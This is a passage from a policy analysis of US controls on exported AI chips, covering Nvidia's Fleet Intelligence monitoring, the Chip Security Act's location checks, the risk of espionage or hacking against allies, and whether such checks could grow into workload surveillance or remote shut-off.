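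Because the requirement is a company policy rather than a law, Nvidia could drop it next year, or extend it to universities, without asking anyone. Allied governments got no comment period like the one for the November rule. They can still regulate what Nvidia does with data from machines on their territory and bargain with Nvidia directly.

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to give the rule a firmer basis in statute. It is also creating a national security team, under a new vice president for global intelligence, that will deal with the US intelligence community. Nvidia did not connect the team to Fleet Intelligence, but an allied official who reads about both in one press release may wonder whether they are connected.

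Mollman reports that Jensen Huang conceded at the Senate hearing on December 3 that smuggling was happening, but defended Nvidia's compliance with export controls and said the company was working to strengthen its safeguards. According to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang denied in his prepared statement that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them.

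### On-site checks

Nvidia's inspectors will also keep visiting customers' sites for what the company calls "post-shipment verifications". At Megaspeed, such visits showed that processors were missing but not where they had gone.

BIS carries out its own checks, partly through export control officers at US embassies. These officers have no right to enter a private building in Germany or Singapore, and in practice they depend on the cooperation of the host government and the company. If a check is refused, BIS can add the company to its public "Unverified List" of companies whose honesty it could not confirm, and suppliers have to take extra steps before selling to anyone on it.

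Inspections work best when they are unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for providing only for "periodic" audits, because a smuggler who knows the date can hide the evidence beforehand. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. Unannounced inspections are also the hardest kind for an ally to accept, at least if the inspectors are foreign and the building houses government work.

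### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers have revised the Chip Security Act several times since May 2025. This section describes the version that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered as an amendment to the defence bill on June 28, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed details since then.

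The bill covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches. It applies whenever someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt. A chip already running in Frankfurt would apparently not need a security mechanism until its owner sold it or moved it abroad.

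Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". These are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the Commerce Secretary adds. This requirement is close to the narrower check that IAPS recommends.

The Secretary could accept several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the site that the US government approved;
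- regular statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Pings are therefore optional, but the Secretary, not the ally, decides whether to require them. If the Secretary accepted audits instead, an ally could in principle satisfy the law without ever connecting its chips to a foreign server, which would suit isolated military machines.

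The second method again favours American owners. A US company or its subsidiary can vouch for its own chips if it keeps continuous and secure control of them. Microsoft could probably do this for a data centre in Frankfurt. A German company could do it only if the Secretary decided it was reliable.

The bill contains no exemption for allies, but it lets the Secretary require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, depending on the risk of diversion and on US foreign policy. For example, the Secretary might require a yearly audit in Germany and pings in Malaysia. The regulations would also have to explain how the requirement works in countries with data-protection laws or laws that keep data inside the country, and allow some flexibility there. This is the bill's main concession to foreign sovereignty, and the Commerce Department would decide how generous to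 make it.

The Secretary could waive the requirements only if the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with US national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. An ally's objection alone would not be enough.

### Reporting and later additions

The bill's reporting duty has loosened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a supportive account of the original bill, described a duty to notify the Commerce Department when an exported chip changed location or turned up somewhere unexpected. Under the June 2026 text, the Department "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to fix a faulty mechanism, which matters for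 honest operators because a slow internet connection could cause a location check to fail.

The bill would also let the Secretary keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current user of each one, and require anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding them to supply the information. The record would resemble the central register CSET recommends, except that the US government would hold it and it would include the users. The bill applies the existing confidentiality rules of US export law to this information and does not give the host country a copy.

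The Secretary would also have to assess possible improvements within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years. The assessments would cover ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. If the Secretary found stronger mechanisms appropriate, the Department could require them in new exports within two years of the assessment, and would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, but the clause does not ban the Secretary from requiring them.

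The bill could also benefit buyers. The Department's reports to Congress would have to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. The original U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) was more explicit, suggesting in its findings that better security could let more partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". Neither version guarantees that any ally will receive more chips.

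### Could companies comply in time?

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Department would have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027 and draft regulations by late September. The requirement would have to be in place by the end of 2027.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and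 that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but other evidence supports it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a working demonstration of ping-based location on an H100, which a small team of engineers built in a few weeks. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its own location tool. Reliably locating every exported chip is harder than either of these, but the claim that it is infeasible is now difficult to defend, especially since the bill would also accept audits.

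The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the bill would add only about $12 million to US government spending over the first several years. It expected the cost to private companies to stay below the level at which Congress treats a mandate as a major burden. The office assessed the version that a House committee approved, and its estimate gives little information about the cost to foreign data centres.

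### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists no vote by the full House or Senate on it as a separate bill. Its supporters have instead attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move in July, along with China's protest. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

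The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would make the principle behind the November rule harder for a later administration to abandon. The House could vote within days, but the Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president would have to sign it.

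The table shows what this means for a data centre with Nvidia chips in four of the countries discussed so far. The first three rows cover law, the next two cover Nvidia's policy, and the last covers a proposal.

| Requirement | Germany | Japan | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS licence for an ordinary purchase by a local company (in force since November 19, 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
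| BIS licence for an ordinary purchase by an American-owned company (same date) | No | No | No, but the exporter must report it | Yes |
| BIS licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered customers more than 12,000,000 TPP (same date) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet Intelligence (announced November 30, 2026, with no start date) | If a non-US neocloud runs it | If a non-US neocloud runs it | If a non-US neocloud runs it | If a non-US neocloud runs it |
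| Visits by Nvidia's inspectors (continuing) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Location check under the Chip Security Act (in the defence bill of December 8, 2026, not yet law) | Yes, perhaps in a lighter form | Yes, perhaps in a lighter form | Yes, perhaps in a stricter form | Yes, perhaps in a stricter form |

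## Could the information be misused against an ally?

All these requirements produce records that somebody has to store. Nvidia already holds the Fleet Intelligence data, and whoever runs the landmark servers would hold the ping results. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could also keep a list of every covered chip and its user. An ally might trust them all to look for smugglers but still worry that they could use the records for other purposes, or that a thief could misuse them.

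### What a spy agency could gain

The most obvious concern is misuse by American intelligence agencies, because the data go to an American company. They could learn how much computing power an ally has, where it is and when it is busy.

Suppose Singapore is negotiating with Washington for licences to import 20,000 more chips. If the American side knew that Singapore's existing chips were running near full load day and night, it would know how badly Singapore needed the new ones and could ask for more in return. A sudden rise in load at a military data centre could also give away a new project months before the defence ministry announced it.

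Much of this information is already available. Nvidia knows what it has sold and roughly where it went, and satellite photographs show new data centres and their power lines. The inventory would mostly add detail. Telemetry would add more, because outside observers can't easily tell how heavily a data centre's chips are being used.

A 2014 presidential directive barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies an advantage, and a 2022 order repeated the ban. The ban does not protect a foreign government's own computing projects from ordinary espionage, and a president can rewrite such orders unilaterally. Fear of a scandal may restrain an agency more than these rules do.

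TechNet, a trade association for American technology companies, warns that allies could see chip tracking as giving the United States "ongoing technical visibility" into systems inside their borders, even if nobody accesses users' data. TechNet has a commercial reason to stress this concern because its members sell to those countries, but the allies also have their own reasons to see tracking this way.

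### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They had it sell many customers machines with weakened ciphers that American and German codebreakers could break. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories.

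The Post named NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey among the victims, and reported that the Americans' readiness to spy on allies surprised even their German partners.

The agencies that exploited Crypto AG's machines were reading diplomatic and military messages, which are far more sensitive than a chip's location or temperature. Their scheme also depended on customers not knowing about it, whereas Nvidia announced its monitoring in a press release and published the software agent's code. Nobody has produced evidence that an intelligence agency controls Nvidia. Still, governments used Crypto AG's machines for decades without being sure whether anyone had tampered with them, and a government that buys a Blackwell chip cannot examine everything inside it either.

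Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know who owned the company. They included Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran jailed for nine months in 1992 on suspicion of spying. A sincere assurance from a company's engineers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Customers also trusted the firm partly because it was Swiss. CSET wants a trusted third party to run the landmark servers, and an ally would be wise to ask who owns and pays that party, wherever it is based.

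### The 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme that had been obtaining emails, chats and stored files from large American internet companies since 2007.

In October 2013, Der Spiegel reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile number had been on an NSA target list since 2002. President Obama said that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but he did not say whether it had in the past. German prosecutors opened an investigation in 2014 and dropped it a year later because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court. According to a 2006 NSA memo published by the Guardian, one American official had given the agency the phone numbers of 35 world leaders.

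In 2017 Der Spiegel reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied on the United States too, monitoring targets there, including the White House, between 1998 and 2006.

The Merkel case suggests that being an ally does not protect a government from spying, but it otherwise has little in common with chip monitoring, because a phone tap picks up conversations. PRISM is a closer match. American companies held foreigners' data for ordinary business reasons, and secret orders required them to hand some of it over without the customers' knowledge. Nvidia could be secretly ordered to hand over its telemetry in the same way, although that data would show how machines were running rather than what people had written.

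### What American law could compel

The CLOUD Act is the best-known American power over foreign data, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests. In 2013, federal investigators in a drugs case served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant did not reach data outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

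The act created no new kind of legal demand. Investigators still need a warrant for the content of communications and a court order or subpoena for most other records, and they must be investigating a crime. Prosecutors tracing servers that had vanished from a Malaysian data centre could, for instance, ask Nvidia for the machines' history. To spy on an ally this way, officials would have to use a criminal case as a pretext.

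Chip data probably fall within the act when Nvidia holds them. The act applies to companies that provide communications, storage or processing services to the public over a network. Fleet Intelligence is a cloud service that stores and analyses customers' data, and Nvidia offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. A company that only times replies from chips may not count as a provider, but that would give its data little protection, because prosecutors can subpoena business records from almost any company under American jurisdiction, including records kept abroad.

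Moving German customers' records to Frankfurt would not put the records out of the US government's reach as long as Nvidia could still retrieve them. A verifier that Germans owned and ran, with no business in the United States, would be much harder to compel.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law behind PRISM, fits the spying scenario better. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a privacy group's briefing, describes it as authority to compel American communications providers to help with surveillance of non-Americans abroad. The surveillance need not involve a crime. A special court approves the programme's general rules, and officials then choose the individual targets. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a legal briefing, lists "foreign governments" among the approved subjects, along with terrorism,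 weapons proliferation and drugs.

Information about an ally's national computing project could plausibly count as foreign intelligence under Section 702. The law does not permit bulk collection, so the NSA could not demand the records of every chip in Germany. It would have to name particular targets, but a country has a limited number of ministries and neoclouds, and a dozen accounts might cover most of the important chips.

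It is less clear from public information whether Nvidia counts as a provider under section 702. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. CyberScoop reported that critics feared the change could greatly expand surveillance. Fleet Intelligence would probably qualify even under the older wording. Pings arguably would not, because US law's definition of an electronic communication excludes signals from a "tracking device". No court has publicly said whether a chip that confirms its location is a tracking device.

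Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), which reports that agencies had used it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The surveillance did not stop, because the court had authorised another year of it in March 2026 and the government may keep relying on those orders until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains.

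Without new legislation, an older part of FISA would then apply, and the US government would need a separate court order for each target. That requirement would protect a private neocloud fairly well. It would protect a ministry less, because the US government has to show that its target is a "foreign power" or an agent of one, and the law counts every foreign government as a foreign power, including allied ones.

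BIS has the most direct access. Export rules require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. BIS can also issue subpoenas, and it does not need to suspect a crime. The signed Fleet Intelligence inventory exists partly so that customers can give it to BIS auditors. Nobody needs power and utilisation data to show where a chip is, but BIS might argue in an investigation that the data helps show how much computing power a data centre was selling to Chinese customers.

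The confidentiality rules in US export law mainly restrict public disclosure of the information BIS collects, and they allow BIS to share it with other agencies.

| Legal power | Who uses it, and for what | Does it reach chip inventories and locations? | Does it reach power and utilisation data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Investigators, in a criminal case | Yes, if Nvidia holds them | Yes, if Nvidia holds them |
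| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies, for information about foreigners abroad | Probably, though bare pings are open to argument | Probably |
| Export-record demands | BIS, to enforce export controls | Yes | Perhaps, in an investigation |

### Does it help that companies hold the data?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the government would not have the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would receive the location data, with no live feed to any agency, and would go to the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Dorsey (2026) makes a similar case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary republished by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dorsey argues that companies would have to detect and report possible diversion but would not have to give up control of their customers' information.

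That account was fair for the May 2025 bill but fits the June 2026 text less well, because the government's own register could include chips whose owners nobody suspected.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence records feed into BIS audits. To find out whether any chips are missing, an auditor has to check all of them, so an honest neocloud's full inventory could also reach the US government without any sign of smuggling. Having a company hold the records offers little protection against the legal powers above, because they all work by making companies hand things over.

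The Action Fund also argues, correctly, that chip companies already collect much more than a location check would. This is a good defence of pings but not of monitoring in general, because the Action Fund's own example is that power patterns could reveal when a company is training AI, which an ally might want to hide. Customers had also opted into that monitoring when NVIDIA first offered it, while foreign neoclouds may soon have no such choice.

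Nvidia has interests on both sides, because it earns a great deal from foreign sales and needs Congress to keep allowing them. Stanciuc reports Bloomberg's view that the November announcement departed from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to face Congress. The Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation sell no chips, but the Action Fund campaigns for the bill and Dorsey's article supports it.

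### Breaking into the monitoring system

A thief would need no legal authority. The most worrying thief is a hostile state, which could use the inventory to plan cyberattacks and, in a war, to help choose targets. A criminal gang might instead sell the inventory or blackmail the companies listed in it.

Hackers have broken into comparable systems before. In 2004 and 2005 intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's exchanges. Greek prosecutors later sought the arrest of a former American embassy official, so the intruders may have been working for an ally, the United States.

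In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, although the hackers exploited only a small fraction of them. Customers also install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent to monitor important machines. Nvidia designed it only to read data, but a tampered update could do more. A careful customer could build each version from the public source code, though many would probably just install the update.

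The organisations that would guard the data have been hacked before. A gang called Lapsus$ stole employees' login details and internal files from Nvidia in 2022. The following year Chinese hackers read the emails of the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls and would keep any government register of chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that an attacker who found a flaw in the Chip Security Act's location mechanism could learn where the most sensitive chips are, since the same chips are used in government, military and hospital systems. Old chips might keep such a flaw for years after it was fixed in newer models, and security teams already struggle to maintain old equipment. The centre is a non-profit that works closely with an industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, so it isn't disinterested, but these concerns are common among security engineers.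 They are more pressing for allies because the Act's June 2026 text exempts chips in the United States.

Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, raised a similar objection in Tech Policy Press. He feared that tracking would do more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them. He was writing about chips with beacons, GPS parts or "call home" features. A chip that only answers a landmark server broadcasts nothing, but someone still keeps a record of its answers.

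Supporters reply that using timed signals to check a chip's location needs no new access to data. The Action Fund says a software update would be enough and could use the secure channel through which Nvidia's chips already prove their identity. The check would run separately from the customer's work, as a temperature sensor does.

This mostly answers the fear that a ping could give access to an AI model or a patient's records. Any code that responds to outside messages can still contain mistakes, but the code for signing a random number can be short and easy to check. TechNet's complaint that nobody has tested such mechanisms at scale is fair, but it is a better argument for a trial before a mandate than for no mandate.

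The location records would also need protection, because a thief who got into the database holding them would not need to attack any chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could locate chips accurately around the world, and that operators could rent them from cloud companies. That would make the system cheap, but someone would have to secure up to 500 rented machines as well as the database.

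Both sides also bring up the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. A year later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treats this as proof that built-in access invites intruders, but it is better evidence that owners will find ways around a monitoring feature than that strangers will get in through one. The Action Fund is right that a location check differs from Clipper in the most important respect, because it gives nobody the means to read anything.

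### How strong is the evidence for each danger?

The Crypto AG case proves that governments have spied on allies through technology the allies bought, and the 2013 Snowden documents show that American companies can become part of such spying. Nobody has shown that an agency has done the same with chip-monitoring data. An agency would also gain less from this data than from reading a minister's messages, so it would have less reason to take the risk.

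A government could already legally compel disclosure of the data. BIS will almost certainly see some allied companies' inventories, since Nvidia is requiring the tool for that purpose. Whether this is misuse depends on what BIS does with the information. An intelligence agency could probably obtain telemetry too, but there is no public case of one trying.

Hackers have breached monitoring software, Nvidia and the Commerce Department, though there is no public report of anyone stealing a chip inventory. Theft is probably the most serious danger for most allies, because the thief could be an enemy and a promise from Washington would not prevent it. Two other risks remain speculative: that a hacker could use a location ping to reach the chip's computations, and that American agencies would pass an ally's figures to American companies.

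## Would location checks grow into surveillance or remote shut-off?

An ally could accept the risk of misuse and theft and still object to location checks because of what they might lead to. This is usually a slippery-slope argument, which for chips has four steps. Suppose a neocloud in Singapore agrees in 2027 to let a landmark server ping its chips.

1. The location checks become routine for every exported chip.
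2. Location does not show who is using the chips, so Washington, or Nvidia under pressure from Washington, makes telemetry compulsory too.
3. Telemetry supports only guesses about what the chips are doing, so a later rule demands workload verification, and the neocloud has to prove what kind of computation it is running.
4. Officials who can see a forbidden use want to stop it, so new chips come with a way for someone in America to slow, lock or switch them off.

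A location check does not logically require a kill switch, and a government could check locations for thirty years without ever asking for more. The argument that checks would grow into surveillance or remote shut-off is only as strong as the reasons for expecting one step to make the next more likely.

### What could push from one step to the next

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the American law professor Volokh (2003), tries to make the metaphor testable. It defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Its main example is gun registration leading to gun confiscation. By this definition, the risk depends on whether later voters, legislators and judges will draw a line between A and B, not on whether a clear line can be drawn. Supporters of location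 checks often point out, correctly, that a chip's location and its workload are technically quite different, but a future Congress may disregard that difference.

One of the mechanisms Volokh describes is that the first step makes the second easier. A gun register, for example, would let police confiscate guns without searching every home, because they would know who owned them. How well this applies to chips depends on the kind of check. A central register of chips and their users would make a selective shut-off easier, because officials would know which chips served which ministry. With software like Fleet Intelligence, compulsory telemetry would take almost no extra work, because Nvidia would only have to stop customers from switching it off. A bare ping would help an official very little, since code that signs a random number does not help measure power draw.

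A rule can also create demand for tougher enforcement. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, uses marijuana as its example. Some people would rather keep it legal, but once a ban exists, they prefer harsh enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. Similarly, a senator who never much wanted to track allies' chips could support tougher enforcement if smugglers were evading a tracking law. Location checks cannot detect rentals to Chinese companies, and the November 2026 rule makes that gap more awkward because BIS now limits such rentals but has mostly paperwork to enforce the limit.

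Attitudes may change too, because people tend to assume that an existing law is a proper one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban guns altogether and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly as a way to "desensitize the public" to later measures. A data centre operator that has reported its chips' locations for ten years may stop thinking of the chips as simply its own property. American export law has never treated them that way, so it is mainly buyers' attitudes that would change.

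Monitoring could also expand through changes too small for an ally to contest. If Nvidia asked for hourly readings instead of daily ones, or added a field to the inventory, a trade minister would look petty for raising it with Washington. After a dozen such changes, the ally might be handing over data it would have refused to share if Nvidia had asked for it all at once.

Volokh does not think every mechanism works in every case. For gun registration he finds only two plausible: registration makes confiscation easier and, relatedly, the register could give police legal grounds to search. He also notes that a first step sometimes makes the second less likely. His article is mainly about legislatures and courts, whereas BIS can act by regulation and Nvidia can announce a change, so chip policy can tighten or loosen faster. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest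 chip control yet, four months after BIS published it.

Unlike American gun owners, foreign chip owners also can't vote in American elections, so resistance in Washington has to come largely from the companies that sell to them. Those companies lobby hard, but they do it to protect their sales, and they may well give up some of their customers' privacy in exchange for permission to keep exporting.

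### What has already moved

Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for non-US neoclouds in about a year, without a new law. This is the best evidence that location checks could expand. It is weaker evidence about telemetry, because Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds may still switch off the operating data.

Nvidia could also have commercial reasons to want more data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, note that some customers have linked large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. If Nvidia could see how its chips were being used, it could stop customers from using cheap gaming chips in place of its more expensive AI chips.

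Export controls have also widened from shipping chips to renting them. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December defence bill also includes the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Volokh calls this kind of pattern political momentum, in which one side's success makes its next proposal easier to pass. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senator Tim Scott signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time.

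But the rental rule is weak evidence that location checks lead to broader controls. BIS wrote it to close a gap in the older controls that Chinese companies were using, at a time when no law required location checks. The rule shows that Washington closes gaps when it finds them, and an ally that blocked location checks would still have faced it.

### The workload clause

The fear that Congress wants to know what chips are computing comes from the Chip Security Act that Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to study the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of several techniques, including "workload verification methods" and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary judged any of the techniques appropriate, the Department would have had to require them in exported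 chips within two years of the study.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes the bill's second item, to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, as slowing them down or fitting a kill switch. The bill did not use those words at that point, but it is hard to see what else the phrase would have meant.

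A July 2025 redraft for the U.S. House of Representatives appears to delete both items, though its deletions and additions are run together. It also adds a disclaimer about kill switches. Neither item is in the August draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), or in the June 2026 text.

| Version | Study workload verification? | Study ways to modify smuggled chips? | If the Secretary finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | Kill-switch disclaimer? |
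|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Yes | Yes | The Department must require it | No |
| July 2025 | Apparently removed | Apparently removed | The Department must require it | Yes |
| August 2025 | No | No | The Department must require it | Yes |
| June 2026 | No | No | The Department may require it | Yes |

However, in March 2026, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, wrote in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest version raised the possibility of requiring workload verification. The phrase may have returned for a while, or Flynn may have had an older text in mind. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the version that the committee approved, lists audits, attestations and location trackers as the likely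 mechanisms. The office expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff. That is enough to run a licensing scheme but too few to review what exported chips around the world are computing.

The explicit clause is therefore gone, but some loose wording remains. The June 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives still requires the Secretary to study "any other method" that seems appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. Its first assessment covers mechanisms to detect whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", and access concerns how a chip is used rather than where it is. A later Secretary could study workload verification under either phrase, and might be able to require it after consulting the public.

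The drafts generally became narrower, contrary to what the slippery-slope argument predicts. The early versions let the Secretary look for mechanisms to serve any foreign policy objective of the United States. By June 2026, that phrase was also gone. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the December bill's requirement as tracking to combat smuggling and do not mention workloads.

A suspicious ally could answer that workload verification was in the first draft, so somebody in Washington wanted it from the beginning. Volokh argues that it can be rational to distrust even a minor proposal from people known to favour a much bigger one, unless the minor proposal is clearly very good.

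### Proposals to slow or lock chips

Researchers outside Congress have gone further. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could produce trustworthy reports on how much computation a training run used, what data went into it and which training techniques the developer used. These reports are meant to let an outsider check a claim without seeing the model. The researchers also discuss encrypting the links between chips so that a regulator could limit how many work together.

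Their most powerful proposal is offline licensing. In a typical design, the chip would contain a secure counter and run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a short message signed with the licensing authority's secret key. Each licence covers a certain amount of use. When it runs out, the operator has to load a new one, which can be done from a file without an internet connection. The authority can therefore stop a chip by declining to issue the next licence, without sending a command. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location reports could be a basis for deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

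*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes a draft regulation that would favour chips with approved security features. Burga wanted BIS to lower the number of chips that a company in certain countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and India, could import each year without a licence. The limit would fall from about 1,700 H100s to 200, but companies could keep the higher limit if their chips had the approved features. These could be location checks, a mechanism "significantly throttling performance", especially if the chip moved to a forbidden destination, or both. The import limits belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has since rescinded, but BIS could offer the same bargain under other licences.

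Neither paper proposes shutting down an ally's legally owned chips. Burga opposes forcing companies to build in immature features, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance if designers were careless. But a lock works from a list of permitted places or users, and someone with the right key could change that list so that a chip blocked in Shenzhen is also blocked in Singapore.

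O'Gara and colleagues also recommend developing the tools before anyone has decided whether to use them, because hardware changes take years. This is a sensible way to plan research, but it closely resembles the cost-lowering mechanism Volokh describes, since a government that already has the tools is more likely to consider using them.

### What stands in the way

The Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government listen, is the best historical case of such a plan failing. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that makers of secure telephones use it. The government would split each chip's unique key into two halves and store them with separate agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration hoped large government orders would make the chip the standard.

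Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the Clipper chip. Matt Blaze's discovery of a flaw in 1994 hurt the plan further, few people outside government bought the phones that used the chip, and by 1996 the plan had failed. The administration then tried export controls. From the end of 1996, it let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. Customers abroad could buy encryption without key recovery from other countries, and in 2000 the United States dropped most of the restrictions.

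The US government pushed for access for about seven years and lost, which should reassure allies a little. But American companies and voters led the opposition because Clipper would have affected their own calls, whereas the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States. Good encryption was also easy to get elsewhere, unlike good AI chips today.

Supporters of the Act say they do not want to go further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorses it as a way to verify location "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". One of the researchers behind the O'Gara paper came from the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation, so an ally applying Volokh's rule of suspicion might not be fully reassured. The bill's own disclaimer, however, does not forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch or "geofencing", a mechanism that stops a chip from working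 outside a permitted area. It also preserves all the Secretary's other powers under export law.

Not every new step would need a new act of Congress. Burga points out that BIS can attach conditions to export licences under a 2018 law. BIS had already made one of its programmes for approved foreign data centres depend on verifying that the chips were still in the right country. It could probably ask for telemetry in the same way, at least from buyers who need a licence. That now includes buyers in Singapore, but not those making ordinary purchases in Germany.

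Volokh observes that fear of a slippery slope can block a good first step, and that a firm limit on later steps makes the first one easier to accept. A sentence in the Act forbidding kill switches in allied countries would make location checks much easier to accept than a sentence saying that nobody has ordered such switches.

Technical limits are a stronger barrier than law, at least to the later steps. A location ping can't show what a chip is computing, however much the ping is improved. Reliable workload reports and licences need parts that resist tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and nobody can add those parts to chips already in use.

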